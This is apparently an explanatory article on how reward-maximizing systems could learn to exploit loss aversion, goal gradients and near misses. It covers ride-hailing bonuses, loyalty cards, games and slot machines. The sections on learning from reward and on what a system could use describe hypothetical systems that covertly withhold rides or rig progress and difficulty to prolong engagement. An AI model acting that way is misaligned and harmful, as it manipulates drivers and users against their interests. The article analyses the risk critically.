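# How reward-maximizing systems learn to exploit human reference points and near-miss targets

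## Reference points, targets and systems that learn from reward

A target is a level of output, spending or play at which someone grants a reward or status, such as the hundredth ride of the week, the tenth stamp on a card or the score that unlocks the next level. People tend to work harder as they get close to a target, and many feel a shortfall as a loss rather than just a smaller gain. Whoever sets, moves or displays the target therefore has some influence over how long people keep going. *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (Dubal, 2023) reports that an Uber driver who had finished 95 of the 96 rides he needed for a $100 bonus waited 45 minutes for the last one, at ten at night in a popular area.

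That may have been bad luck. But more generally, can a system instructed only to maximize effort or engagement (measured use, such as time, sessions, trips or purchases) discover that people keep going when they are one step short of a reward, and then put them in that position?

### Gains, losses and the line between them

A reference point is the level against which a person judges an outcome as a gain or a loss. The idea is central to prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 as an account of how people choose under risk. Write x for the outcome minus the reference point. The simplest version of their value function is then

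v(x) = x if x ≥ 0

v(x) = λx if x < 0, with λ > 1.

Loss aversion is the tendency to weigh a shortfall below the reference point more heavily than an equal gain above it, and λ is its strength. Suppose λ = 2 and a driver expects to earn $200 in a day. If she earns $220, x is 20 and the value is 20. If she earns $180, x is −20 and the value is −40, so the $20 shortfall weighs twice as much as the $20 gain.

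The slope also affects her incentive to continue. Each further dollar adds two units of value below the reference point but only one above it, so her incentive is twice as strong just below that point as just above it.

Two is a reasonable round figure for λ, but estimates vary. In *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024) pooled 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean of 1.955. The Behavioral Scientist's glossary entry *Loss aversion* lists lower figures: about 1.74 after correcting the same analysis for publication bias, 1.31 in a separate analysis of individual risky choices, and about 1.07 in studies with gains and losses of matching size in no particular order. Four large surveys of US households gave a median of 2, but a gamble to win €6 implied only about 1.1. That last figure is a reason for caution here because many digital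 targets put little or no money at stake. However, a system that learns from behaviour does not need a value for λ, as long as people near a target behave differently from people far from one.

The location of the reference point is separate from the steepness of the function below it. The usual assumption is that the reference point is the status quo, meaning what a person has now. The Behavioral Scientist recounts an experiment in which people who had just received a coffee mug asked a median of $5.25 for it, while people without one offered $2.25 to $2.75. Loss aversion could explain the gap if owners saw selling the mug as a loss and buyers saw getting it as a gain, but so could other things, such as inertia.

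The economists Kőszegi and Rabin (2006), in *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, argue that the reference point is what people expect rather than the status quo. They point out that in nearly all the experiments that seem to support the status quo, people also expect to keep what they have, so the evidence fits both accounts. The accounts can differ when someone who expected a salary of $60,000 gets $50,000, because under the expectations account she feels a loss even if she is richer than before. When expectations are uncertain, the model compares the outcome with each possibility. If she thought $0 and $100 equally likely and receives $50, the straight-line formula with λ = 2 gives half of 50 minus half of 100, or −25, so a result exactly at the average feels like a loss.

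In their model, the more likely a purchase seemed beforehand, the more a buyer will pay to avoid going without, because missing out has become a loss. By the same logic, a driver who hears on Monday that a bonus is well within reach will feel a greater loss if she misses it on Friday. Someone who learns five minutes ahead that a long-expected $100 will not arrive also still feels the loss in their model, because feelings adjust more slowly than beliefs. This matters for moving targets, where the payer changes the true distance to the target, or discloses it late, after work has begun.

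Goals are the third source of reference points. Heath, Larrick and Wu (1999), in *Goals as reference points*, present evidence that a goal inherits the properties of the value function. These include diminishing sensitivity, which means that a step close to the reference point counts for more than the same step far away. The straight-line formula leaves this out. Collins, in *Reference dependence*, retells their example of two women who usually do 25 sit-ups. One day Sally sets herself a goal of 31 and Trish a goal of 39, and both stop, tired, at 35. Both have done ten more than usual, but measured against their goals, with losses weighted by λ = 2, Sally scores +4 and Trish −8.

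A goal is the easiest of the three sources for an outsider to supply. An app has little control over what people own and only some over what they expect, but it can give them a goal by showing a number on the screen.

### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that Sutton and Barto, in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*, define as learning how to map situations to actions so as to maximize a numerical reward. Nobody tells the learner which actions are right, so it has to find out by trial and error. At each step it receives some information about its surroundings (the state), takes an action, and gets back a single number (the reward). Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. When an action brings low reward, the learner may change the policy to favour another action in that situation.

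*A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) describes the system Lyft uses to match drivers to riders. Lyft introduced it in all its markets in 2021, and it brings in more than $30 million a year in extra revenue. For each driver, the state is the driver's location, the time, and nearby supply and demand. The action is to serve a request or stay idle for a while. The reward is what the driver earns from the ride, or zero for idling.

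The system does not simply grab the largest fare on offer, because rewards can come late. It estimates the value of each state, which is the total reward to expect from there on, with later rewards counting for less:

V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], where γ lies between 0 and 1.

A driver may earn more over an evening by waiting fifteen minutes near an airport than by taking a $30 fare to an empty suburb, where the driver could be stranded. So a learner of this kind can come to prefer an action that earns nothing in itself if it tends to lead somewhere profitable.

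To find such actions, the system has to explore. Sutton and Barto describe the dilemma that a learner collects reward by repeating what has worked, but can discover something better only by trying something new. For example, an app might pick a weekly ride target for each driver and be rewarded for the number of rides driven. At first it offers 60 to some, 80 to others and 100 to the rest, more or less at random. If the drivers with a target of 80 drive most, it offers 80 more often and begins trying 75 and 85. Its targets change how much the drivers drive, which determines the reward that shapes its next targets. The target it settles on may exploit a reference point and a loss, even though nothing in this feedback loop represents either.

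Such a system's state and reward strongly affect what it can learn. The state that Azagirre and colleagues define does not include the number of rides a driver still needs for a bonus, so the policy cannot respond directly to that number. The reward also discourages keeping a driver idle unless a better ride is likely to follow. Lyft's matcher is therefore good evidence that platforms let reinforcement learning decide who gets the next ride, but it does not show that the system withholds rides from people close to a bonus. A system whose state included the number of rides left before a bonus, and whose reward was hours online, might learn to do that.

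### What counts as manipulation

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) set out four features that any definition of manipulation has to address: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. They do not settle on one definition.

A system has an incentive to influence someone when doing so would raise the reward it receives in training. For example, a video recommender rewarded for engagement could steer viewers into a long series, where the hours they have already spent keep them watching. The incentive alone doesn't show that the system will behave this way, since it may have too little data or training to find the behaviour.

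Intent means less here than it does in everyday speech. In their sense, a system intends a behaviour if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects its objective. They make no claim about an inner life, and they stress that designers remain responsible. The intent criterion is meant to separate systematic patterns from accidents, so a system that takes a covert and harmful action once, while exploring, does not yet have intent. One possible test is to alter how the action affects people and see whether the system changes its behaviour in a way that preserves its influence.

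Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change what they do, believe or prefer. Influence that the person knows about is persuasion if they agree to it and coercion if they don't. It is unclear how unaware someone must be for the influence to count as covert, because hardly anyone understands the software they use. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), which applies these ideas to the Act's wording, accepts covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it sometimes backfires.

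Judging whether an action harmed someone means asking whether they would have been better off, on balance, without it. The answer depends on what one imagines happening instead. A player might compare an evening on a rigged game with an evening on an honest one or an evening asleep, and choosing between those baselines is partly a value judgement.

A usable definition of a manipulative target draws on all four. It is a target that a person or a system sets, moves or displays so as to raise someone's effort through a bias, covertly and against that person's interest. The words "so as to" cover both incentive and intent, and the definition can include a system that no one instructed to manipulate.

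An honest loyalty card does not count as exploitation because it is not covert. Suppose a café prints "tenth coffee free" on a card and stamps it at each visit. The café has an incentive to sell more coffee and intends to do so, and the card may well work through a bias, with customers coming back sooner as they near the last stamp. But the rule is printed on the card, customers can count their stamps, and they get the free coffee when promised. Even if customers do not notice that they are coming back sooner, that alone does not make the card covert, because by that standard nearly every discount would be covert too.

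A programmer might rig a progress bar to race to 90 percent and then crawl, so that users who meant to quit stay to the end. The incentive and intent are clear, and both belong to people. The bar is covert because it works only while users believe it. Whether it does harm depends on what users get for finishing. Someone who finishes a tax return because of the bar may be glad of it, but someone who fills in forty pages for a worthless voucher has lost an evening. Carroll and colleagues call such tricks deceptive design and note that people generally craft them by hand.

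The hardest of the three examples is a game that adjusts its own difficulty and is rewarded for minutes played. After many trials, it settles on levels that a certain kind of player narrowly loses, because those players try again. The reward creates the incentive. No human intended the result, but the system meets the weaker test of intent if it reliably produces narrow defeats and switches to something else for players whom they drive away. Players mistake the defeats for near successes of their own, so the influence is covert. Whether it harms them varies, since some want this kind of contest and others would otherwise have stopped an hour earlier and been happier. A definition that required a designer to be at fault would miss this case. Leaving harm out of the definition would condemn every well-paced game.

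### Three claims to keep apart

Arguments about targets often conflate three claims that need different evidence. The first is that a design affects people's behaviour, for instance that a lump sum at 96 rides keeps drivers out longer than the same money spread over every ride. An experiment that randomly assigns drivers to the two schemes can settle this, but not who introduced the scheme or why. The second is that a company chose the design, and the evidence for this is in memos, code, patents and testimony. The third is that an algorithm learned the design, meaning its policy came to produce the pattern because the pattern raised reward. Establishing this requires access to the policy and its training history, or an experiment that changes the reward and checks whether the pattern disappears.

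Any one of these can be true without the others. People chose the loyalty card's design, and no system learned it. A company can choose a design that has no effect, and a learning system can find an effective one without its owners noticing. In a mixed case, managers might make minutes played the reward, later read in a report that players are losing narrowly more often, and leave the system running. From then on, they are choosing to keep a difficulty that the system set.

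The case of the driver stuck on 95 rides shows how easily the separate claims can be confused. *The House Always Wins* calls his wait "an engineered outcome", but the driver, who suspected that the app was passing him over, said he could not verify it. Matching software can pass over a nearby driver for reasons unrelated to a bonus. Azagirre and colleagues give an example from Lyft in which a waiting rider is two minutes from Driver B and three from Driver A, and another rider, about to appear, is five minutes from B and ten from A. Sending B to the first rider and A to the second takes twelve minutes of pickup time in total. The reverse takes eight, so A gets the first rider even though B is closer. One such decision would not explain a 45-minute wait. But a run of them on a slow night, a rule written by a manager, and a policy that had learned to hold back the last rides before a bonus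 could all look the same to the driver.

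## How effort changes as people near a target

In the early 1930s the psychologist Clark Hull timed how long rats took to cross each six-foot section of a straight runway leading to food. The rats ran faster the closer they got. This rise in effort as the distance to a target shrinks is called the goal gradient. In 1948 another experimenter stopped rats partway and measured how hard they pulled towards the food. The rats stopped nearer to it pulled harder.

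The same pattern took much longer to find in people. *Impatient to Receive or Impatient to Achieve* (Jang, Urminsky and Goswami, 2023) mentions early experiments on how fast people walked towards food or money, and how they pulled on an apparatus to get a cigarette. Neither found a gradient, and the first clear evidence came from a coffee shop.

### A coffee card and a song-rating site

In *The Goal-Gradient Hypothesis Resurrected*, Kivetz, Urminsky and Zheng (2006) gave customers of a university café a card that earned a free coffee after ten purchases. They tracked each purchase using serial numbers on the stamps, which customers did not know about, and collected 949 completed cards covering nearly 10,000 coffees. The average gap between purchases shrank by 0.7 days, or 20 percent, between the first stamp and the last. Customers filled a card in 24.6 days, compared with the 29.4 days it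 would have taken at the pace of the first gap. The researchers estimated that a typical cardholder bought two extra coffees a month to earn one free one.

Customers might have sped up because they were getting used to the coffee, or because they bought more as the term went on. To test this, the researchers gave 42 customers a look-alike card that earned no reward, and paid them $20 however much they drank. These customers slowed down as their cards filled. Completed cards are also a biased sample, since people who lose interest never hand one in, so the researchers bought back 73 unfinished cards. The holders of these cards had not sped up either. The speed-up therefore depends on the reward, and some people do not show it.

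The best evidence against habit as the explanation comes from 110 customers who filled two cards. They bought a coffee about every 2.1 days near the end of the first card, every 3.1 days at the start of the second, and more often again as they neared the second reward. A growing coffee habit would have carried over to the second card.

The same paper analyses the website Jaboom, where users earned a $25 Amazon certificate by rating 51 songs. Each song took about four minutes, so earning a certificate took more than three hours. As users neared the 51st song, they came back sooner, rated more songs per visit and were less likely to stop. Across the 371 certificates they started, users left 41 times with one song done but only once with 50 done. They left most often right after earning a certificate (80 of 473 departures).

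### Two free stamps

A person with no bias could still speed up near a target, for either of two reasons. A customer who is one stamp short of a free coffee has to buy only one more, while a customer with an empty card has to buy ten. The first customer's free coffee is also closer in time.

Kivetz and colleagues changed how far along customers seemed to be without changing how far they had to go. They randomly gave 108 customers either a 10-stamp card or a 12-stamp card with two stamps already on it, so both groups had to buy ten coffees. Customers with the 12-stamp card filled it in 12.7 days on average (median 10), against 15.6 days (median 15) for the others.

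Their explanation is that effort depends on the share of the original distance that remains:

d = (r − n) / r

Here r is the total number of stamps the card requires, n is the number already on it, and d is the fraction still needed, (r − n)/r. Effort rises as d falls. An empty 10-stamp card has d = 1, while a 12-stamp card with two stamps has d = 10/12, or about 0.83. After five purchases, d is 0.50 for the first card and about 0.42 for the second. Adding the same number of stamps to r and n always lowers d, even though the number still needed stays the same. Taken literally, the formula implies that a 100-stamp card with 90 free stamps would be extremely motivating. The researchers expect it to hold only within a reasonable range, because people also notice absolute amounts.

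There is weak evidence against the idea that the free stamps made the card feel more valuable, like something its holder had already paid for. The researchers asked travellers waiting for trains to imagine losing a pizza loyalty card. Those who imagined having earned two stamps by buying pizzas rated their distress at 2.1 on a seven-point scale. Those with two free stamps rated theirs at 1.7, the same as those with no stamps. The evidence is weak because the question was hypothetical and the differences were small.

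The marketing researchers Joseph Nunes and Xavier Drèze reported a similar result the same year in *The Endowed Progress Effect*. They handed out 300 loyalty cards at a car wash. Half the cards required eight stamps, and the other half required ten but came with two. Of the customers with a head start, 34 percent earned the free wash, compared with 19 percent of the rest. The free stamps made people finish sooner in the café, and at the car wash they also led more people to finish.

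### The pull of a goal from just below

Loss aversion offers another explanation for extra effort near a target, if people treat the target as a reference point. On its own, as in the straight-line formula, it predicts a drop in effort once people reach the goal, but no rise on the way there. The rise comes from diminishing sensitivity, the extra weight of steps close to the reference point. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare uses a value function with both features:

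v(x) = √x if x > 0

v(x) = −2√|x| if x < 0

The next step raises v by only about 0.3 for someone ten steps short of a goal, but by 2 for someone one step short. The first step past the goal adds 1 and the second about 0.4. If each step takes the same effort, a person might sensibly give up when ten steps short but keep going when one step short.

If being near a target affects how hard people try, more performances should fall just inside the target than just outside it. Allen, Dechow and colleagues (2014), in *Reference-Dependent Preferences*, looked for this pattern in 9.5 million marathon finishing times, because many runners aim for a round number. They found that 51.4 percent more runners finished in the last minute before three hours than in the first minute after. At four hours, the difference was 29.6 percent. They also found smaller clusters at half-hours and at many ten-minute marks.

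Marathon finish times cluster around round numbers partly because runners plan for them. Runners' times at 10 kilometres already cluster slightly around the pace for a three-hour finish. But much of the clustering arises at the end of the race. Most people slow down over the last 2.195 kilometres, and runners on pace to finish between 3:55 and 4:02 slowed by 6 to 8 percent, compared with 8 to 11 percent for those on pace to finish about ten minutes earlier or later. About a quarter of all runners sped up at the end, rising to about 35 percent among those right on course for a round number.

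Allen and colleagues went through the other possible causes:

- **Qualifying for the Boston Marathon.** Some of its qualifying times are round numbers, but three hours has not been one since 1989, and the pile there is the largest in percentage terms. At 3:10, leaving out runners for whom that time would count cuts the excess from 7.2 to 5.0 percent.
- **Official pacesetters and nearby runners.** The piles also appear in 3,268 small races with fewer than 200 finishers, where pace teams are very unlikely and the next runner is often minutes away.
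- **Inattention to later digits.** If people noticed only that 3:29 begins differently from 3:30, the pile at 3:20 should be as large as the one at 3:30. It is much smaller.

That leaves the goal itself as the explanation, but runners could respond to it without being loss averse. A runner might get a burst of satisfaction from breaking four hours without feeling any special pain at 4:05. The paper shows mathematically that such a jump in satisfaction would also produce a pile of finish times just under the goal. The jump would motivate only runners who can still make it, whereas loss aversion would push everyone who is behind. In simulations, a loss-aversion coefficient (λ) of 2.25 reproduces the general shape of the data, but so do other values if the share of runners who care about the goal also changes. The best fit at four hours has a λ of 1.77 and only 6 percent of runners caring about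 the mark, so a small minority may be enough to produce a conspicuous pile.

Runners who miss one goal often pick up another. The 2007 Chicago Marathon was run in heat of nearly 90°F, and 98.7 percent of the field ran the second half more slowly than the first. Most had presumably given up on their original goals, yet finishing times still clustered around 4:00, 4:30 and 5:00. A goal can also reduce effort, since runners comfortably ahead of four-hour pace slowed down more than those close to it. Some evidence suggests that people who finish in 4:01 are more likely to enter the same race the next year than people who finish in 3:59. Gambling researchers look for a similar effect in near misses.

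### Bonuses that people can lose

If people weigh a shortfall more heavily than an equal gain, an employer might get more work by paying a bonus at the start and threatening to take it back than by paying it at the end. The pay for any given performance is the same either way. Only the reference point changes, from having no bonus to having one.

In *The Behavioralist Visits the Factory*, Hossain and List tested this idea at a high-tech manufacturing plant in China. Teams produced more when the bonus was framed as something they could lose, but the framing raised their productivity by only about 1 percent.

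An experiment with teachers at first suggested a far larger effect. It involved 150 teachers in Chicago Heights, a struggling district where 64 percent of students met the state's minimum standards, according to KUNC's *Do Scores Go Up When Teachers Return Bonuses* (2012). Some teachers received money up front and had to return it if their students did not improve enough. In *Enhancing the Efficacy of Teacher Incentives through Loss Aversion*, Fryer, Levitt and colleagues reported that this raised maths scores by 0.201 to 0.398 standard deviations, more than they would expect from raising teacher quality by one standard deviation.

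In *Enhancing the Efficacy of Teacher Incentives through Framing*, Fryer, Levitt and colleagues (2022) pooled two waves of the experiment, which reduced the estimated effect to 0.124 standard deviations. The first wave had shown a large effect, but the second showed none. Ordinary end-of-year bonuses raised scores by about 0.051 standard deviations, which could not be distinguished from zero.

A 2022 meta-analysis of 26 experiments comparing loss-framed and gain-framed contracts found that loss framing had an average advantage of 0.16 standard deviations. The advantage was 0.33 in laboratories but 0.02 in the field, and correcting for unpublished results lowered the laboratory figure to 0.02 as well. In *The Negative Consequences of Loss-Framed Performance Incentives*, Pierce, Rees-Jones and Blank (2025) accept that publication bias explains part of the gap. They add that laboratory tasks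 are so simple that people can avoid a loss only by working harder, whereas people in real jobs have other options.

In one experiment, a car manufacturer paid dealers a monthly bonus for reaching a sales target in each of two groups of models. The researchers randomly assigned 294 dealerships to receive $66 million in bonuses either before or after the month's sales. Dealers who got the money first sold 2.31 fewer cars a month on average, a drop of 3.8 percent. The estimate is imprecise (p = 0.086), but it gives no sign of the expected increase.

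However, behaviour did change close to the target. In the model group with the larger bonus, fewer prepaid dealers ended the month just short. Some sold enough to reach the target. Others sold fewer of those cars, and there is some evidence that they turned to the other model group instead. The two responses cancelled out, so average sales in the larger-bonus group stayed about the same. The average therefore hides the effect of the loss frame, but looking at each dealer's distance to target reveals which dealers it pushed to sell more and which it led to give up.

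### Do taxi drivers stop at a daily target?

If people work harder as they approach a goal, they should ease off once they reach it. Taxi drivers are a natural test of this because many decide when to go home. A driver who aims for a fixed sum each day will quit early on busy days and work late on slow ones. Standard economics predicts the reverse, because it makes sense to work longer when an hour pays more.

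Colin Camerer and colleagues (1997), in *Labor Supply of New York City Cabdrivers*, compared hours and earnings in three samples of drivers. In two of them, drivers worked significantly shorter days when hourly earnings were higher. Among inexperienced drivers, hours were roughly 10 percent lower when hourly earnings were 10 percent higher, as would happen if they stopped work each day on reaching a fixed income target.

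The economist Henry Farber doubted this. Hourly earnings are income divided by hours, so recording too many hours for a shift also makes its hourly earnings look too low. Such errors can create a negative relationship between hours and hourly earnings where none exists. Camerer's team had tried to correct for this by using what other drivers earned on the same day. In *Is Tomorrow Another Day?* (2005), Farber instead examined what predicted whether a driver would stop after each trip. The hours already worked mattered most, and income so far had at most a weak effect. In a 2008 paper, he allowed for an income target and found that it would have to vary widely from day to day for the same driver, and that most shifts ended before the driver reached it.

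Vincent Crawford and Juanjuan Meng (2011) then reanalysed Farber's data. They gave each driver two targets, one for income and one for hours, and set both at what the driver could expect on that day of the week. A model with loss aversion then fitted drivers' behaviour well. But in 2015 Farber studied records of New York taxi trips from 2009 to 2013 and found that drivers generally worked more when earnings were higher. It now seems unlikely that most drivers quit at a fixed daily sum, though a softer target based on expectations remains possible.

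The main difficulty in this dispute, as Allen and colleagues point out, is that nobody can observe the drivers' targets, which may differ between people and change over time. But a ride-hailing company that puts a target on the driver's screen knows that target and can compare what drivers do below and above it.

### Close to finishing, or close to the reward

People value rewards less the longer they have to wait for them, which economists call time discounting. A customer with nine stamps on her coffee card is closer to completing it than a customer with two, but she will probably also get her free coffee sooner. Most studies of the goal gradient and most studies of time discounting don't separate the effect of being closer to the goal from the effect of a shorter wait.

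Jang and colleagues separated the effect of completing a goal from the effect of being paid by varying when each happened. Both dates affected people's decisions, which shows that completion matters separately from payment. Participants chose between rewards at different times, so the experiments don't measure how hard anyone would work over a week. Completion may matter partly because it settles whether the reward is coming. In an earlier experiment that the paper describes, most people who had chosen a smaller cheque now over a larger one in two weeks had still not cashed it a week later, so they evidently wanted something other than money to spend.

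The wish to finish can cost people money. Jang and colleagues cite research in which debtors put their payments towards the credit card they were closest to paying off, even when another choice would have saved interest. In other work, people who had nearly completed a task preferred to continue it rather than switch to one with a higher reward. A driver who needs two more rides for a bonus while a rival app offers better fares is in a similar situation.

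It also means that whoever offers a reward can separately choose when people complete the task and when they receive the reward. The café did this in a small way, since the tenth stamp completed the card but customers could claim the free coffee only on their next visit. An app could tell a user that she has "unlocked" a reward today and let her collect it next week, which would give her both the immediate satisfaction of finishing and a reason to come back.

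### What a system could use

The distance to the target is the most obvious information for a learning system to use. Any app that pays a bonus after 60 rides has to count rides, so it already has the number remaining in its records. A system with access to that number could learn to send reminders only to drivers who are close to the bonus. The marathon results suggest that this could be worthwhile even if only a small share of people respond.

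A reward-maximizing system could also change how much of a task appears complete without changing how much is left. A user with five lessons left could see a progress bar that is half full or three-quarters full, depending on where the app starts counting. Kivetz and colleagues' formula predicts more effort with the fuller bar. A system could learn this by testing both bars on a few thousand users.

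Starting credit shows people progress before they have earned any. Kivetz and colleagues note that many reward programmes give new members bonus points, and that managers could easily raise the number of points needed for a reward by the same amount. Members would then seem to be ahead without having gained anything. Researchers designed the 12-stamp card by hand, but a system that can set the total number of stamps and how many are free could arrive at the same card through trial and error.

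Motivation is weakest just after people reach a target. Jaboom's users were most likely to leave just after earning a certificate, and café customers bought coffee less often just after getting a free one. Kivetz and colleagues advise companies to contact customers at that point. A system rewarded for the time users spend would have plenty of data on when they leave, and it could respond by showing a new, partly completed target before the user closes the app.

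## Whether near misses keep people playing

A near miss is a failure that looks or feels close to success, and in a game of skill the player can usually learn something useful from it. A runner who finishes a marathon in 4:01 learns that a slightly faster pace would have got her under four hours. *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines* (Pisklak, Yong and Spetch, 2019) gives the example of a beginner practising basketball free throws. The throws that bring the ball nearer to the hoop are worth repeating, so it makes sense for her to find them encouraging.

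On a slot machine, a near miss might be two cherries and a lemon where three cherries would have won. It gives the player no information about the next spin. The machine runs through about 4.3 billion numbers at roughly a thousand a second, takes whichever number comes up at the moment of the bet, and displays the pictures that go with it. In symbols, a game of skill has

P(win next | near miss) > P(win next | clear miss)

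while on a slot machine the two probabilities are equal.

*Gambling Near-Misses Enhance Motivation to Gamble and Recruit Win-Related Brain Circuitry* (Clark, Lawrence and colleagues, 2009) suggests that gambling games may exploit a way of learning that evolved for skills. A reinforcement learner benefits from giving some value to near misses at target practice, even though they earn nothing, but the same habit would mislead it at a slot machine.

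Manufacturers can make near misses common. Some machines do this with "virtual reels", which weight the draw so that jackpot symbols often stop right next to the line that pays. *The Effect of Losses Disguised as Wins and Near Misses* (Barton, Yazdani and colleagues, 2017) cites an analysis of manufacturers' design documents which found that near misses can occur much more often than they would by chance. There is therefore good evidence that companies chose this design, but it is much less certain that it keeps people playing.

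### Playing on after the wins stop

The psychologist B. F. Skinner wrote in 1953 that almost hitting the jackpot makes people more likely to play, and that this "costs the owner of the device nothing". He reasoned that anything that regularly accompanies a reward becomes somewhat rewarding itself. Cherries accompany wins, so seeing two cherries should be a little rewarding too. Pisklak and colleagues object that later research found this account inadequate. A signal has to predict a reward to become rewarding, and two cherries on a finished spin do not predict a win on the next one.

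Two experiments provide much of the support for Skinner's claim. In both, people played for a while, then the researchers stopped all wins and counted how many more times they played. Kassinove and Schare (2001) showed different groups near misses on 15, 30 or 45 percent of spins. After the wins stopped, the groups played an average of 5.9, 10.3 and 6.7 more spins. This result is a main source of the common claim that near misses work best at about 30 percent. But the standard deviation in the 30 percent group was 11.5, larger than the mean, so a few people who played for a very long time may explain much of the difference. The researchers also stopped the near misses when they stopped the wins, so it is puzzling that near misses would have kept anyone playing.

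Côté and colleagues (2003) avoided that second problem by continuing to show near misses to one group and not the other. The group that saw them played significantly longer. However, in the earlier phase, 9 of the 12 near misses had come just before a win, so a near miss meant a 75 percent chance of winning next time. Like the basketball player, players who took it as a good sign were right. Ordinary slot machines have no such pattern. Only one experiment in a later set of three found that the rate of near misses affected persistence, and the most effective rate was 66 percent.

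Pisklak and colleagues ran a simpler test, first on pigeons. A pigeon pecked a white circle, and three more circles then lit up from left to right. Three reds brought food, which happened on a fifth of trials. Red–red–black counted as a near miss and black–red–red as a "far miss", so both had two red circles. The researchers then replaced every win with either a near miss or a far miss. Eight pigeons pecked an average of 613 times with near misses and 784 times with far misses. In a second version, with blue circles in place of black, the near-miss average was higher (678 against 573). Neither difference was statistically significant (d = 0.53 and 0.45).

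In the human version, students paid 5 cents a play and won 40 cents on a fifth of plays. The wins stopped without warning after 300 plays. Of 296 students, 178 played long enough to reach that point. Whether they then saw near misses or far misses made no significant difference to how long they continued (p = 0.148, effect size Cohen's f = 0.11).

This is only weak evidence that near misses have no effect. The researchers chose their sample size to detect a medium effect (f = 0.25). If the true f were 0.11, a study would need about 650 people for an 80 percent chance of detecting it. They also calculated a Bayes factor of 0.42, which means the data are about 2.4 times as likely if near misses have no effect as if they have one.

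Their third experiment casts doubt on the whole method. Eight new pigeons learned that one of two coloured signals always came before food. They directed about 99 percent of their pecks at that signal, even though pecking it achieved nothing. Once the food stopped, the researchers showed the signal on either 80 or 20 percent of trials, but the birds kept working for about as long in both cases (d = 0.01). Pisklak and colleagues conclude that tests of this kind are unreliable, which weakens both the earlier positive results and their own negative ones. A test that fails to detect the effect of a genuine food signal could easily fail to detect the effect of a near miss.

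### Wanting to continue, speeding up and betting more

Barton and colleagues reviewed 51 experiments, 41 of which dealt with near misses, and concluded that near misses motivate continued play. Much of the support comes from what players said they wanted. Nine studies reported an effect on motivation or persistence, but only three found longer sessions, including those by Kassinove and Schare and by Côté and colleagues. Three others found no effect on how many times people gambled. The studies' methods differed too much for the reviewers to combine the results into a single effect size.

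Clark and colleagues had forty people play a two-reel slot machine for prizes of 50 pence, with near misses on a third of spins. Sometimes the player picked the symbol that would win, and sometimes the computer did. When players had picked it themselves, they rated near misses as less pleasant than clear misses but reported a stronger wish to continue after them. Both effects were about 0.4 standard deviations. Near misses did not increase the wish to continue when the computer had picked, which suggests that players were mistaking them for signs of skill.

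The same researchers scanned the brains of 15 other volunteers. Near misses produced more activity than clear misses in the ventral striatum and the anterior insula, two regions that also responded to wins. This overlap does not establish that the brain treats a near miss as a win, because the extra activity also appeared when the computer had picked the symbol, a condition in which near misses had not increased the first group's wish to continue. A 2014 study offers better evidence that the insula matters, because near misses did not increase motivation in patients with damage to it.

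The systematic review *Neurophysiological correlates of near-wins in gambling* (2024) covers 15 studies of electrical brain responses, only three of which included problem gamblers. *Trait self-responsibility modulates neural responses to near-miss loss* (2026) still describes near misses as unpleasant but motivating. But a brain response cannot show how long someone will play, and Pisklak and colleagues complain that researchers have often inferred persistence from such measures without observing it.

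The best recent evidence on behaviour comes from Palmer, Ferrari and Clark's *The near-miss effect in online slot machine gambling* (2024). They registered their hypotheses in advance and recruited people online to play a simulated three-reel machine that showed near misses on a third of spins. The table compares their results with the earlier ones.

| Measure | Palmer and colleagues: near misses compared with clear misses | Earlier results |
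|---|---|---|
| Stated wish to continue | Stronger (169 people) | Stronger in Clark and colleagues, if the player picked the symbol |
| Pleasantness | More pleasant (169 people, then 148 in a repeat) | Less pleasant in Clark and colleagues |
| Time before the next spin | Shorter (170 people) | One study each for longer, shorter and no difference in Barton and colleagues |
| Size of the next bet | Larger (172 people) | One study each for larger, smaller and no difference in Barton and colleagues |
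| Further plays once wins stop | Not measured | No significant difference in Pisklak and colleagues (178 people) |

All four differences that Palmer and colleagues found were statistically significant. In their *Open Practices Disclosure*, they report departing from the plan once, by using a different statistical test for bet size because the data were not normally distributed. Each person contributes many spins to a study like this, so even a small difference can be significant, and the results are better evidence of the effects' direction than of their practical importance. Hostility among the replicators probably doesn't explain the reversed result for pleasantness, since Luke Clark led the 2009 study and also worked on this one. The reversal suggests that near misses can motivate people without frustrating them.

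### How both sets of results could be right

Faster play after a near miss does not show that the player will stay longer. A player who intends to stop after 200 spins will stay for 20 minutes at six seconds a spin, but for less than 17 minutes at five seconds. If she intends to stay for half an hour instead, the faster pace means 360 spins rather than 300. Banerjee, Noël and Chen (2025) describe a study of a commercial online game in which gamblers were more likely to stop after a loss than after a win, and those who continued staked less but played faster.

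The experiments also cover different periods. Palmer and colleagues measured the next spin, in a game where people could still win. Pisklak and colleagues counted every play in a long run of losses. A near miss could affect the next few seconds without having a lasting effect.

Pisklak's game may simply have been too plain to produce a near-miss effect. King-Parker and Sharman (2026), in *Investigating Outcome Types and Betting Strategies in Roulette*, relay the criticism that it lacked the spinning reels and fuller display of a real slot machine. Its circles did appear one after another, so it kept some of the suspense. Pisklak and colleagues reply that the well-known positive studies include no claim that the effect depends on such conditions. If it does, Skinner's general explanation is wrong, though slot-machine designers could still be right that near misses keep people playing their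 machines.

With scratch cards, too, people have wanted to gamble more after near misses without gambling more. An earlier study had suggested that near misses might lead people to buy more cards. Stange and Dixon (2020) tested this with 138 students, who could either keep their winnings or spend $5 on another card. Near misses increased their urge to gamble, but FORRT's *Increased Urge to Gamble Following Near-Miss Outcomes May Drive Purchasing Behaviour*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records no difference in how many bought another card.

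Sundali, Safford and Croson (2012), in *The impact of near-miss events on betting behavior*, studied real betting by an estimated 36 roulette players during a single evening at a Nevada casino. They found no evidence that near misses led people to play longer. Some players became more likely to bet on a number that had nearly won, and others less likely. The sample was small, but these differences matter because opposite reactions can cancel out, as they did among the car dealers. Few of the persistence experiments included problem gamblers, who may react differently. In the University of Alberta's *Near misses on slot machines may not encourage continued gambling*, Pisklak calls for other researchers to test this group.

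### Losses disguised as wins

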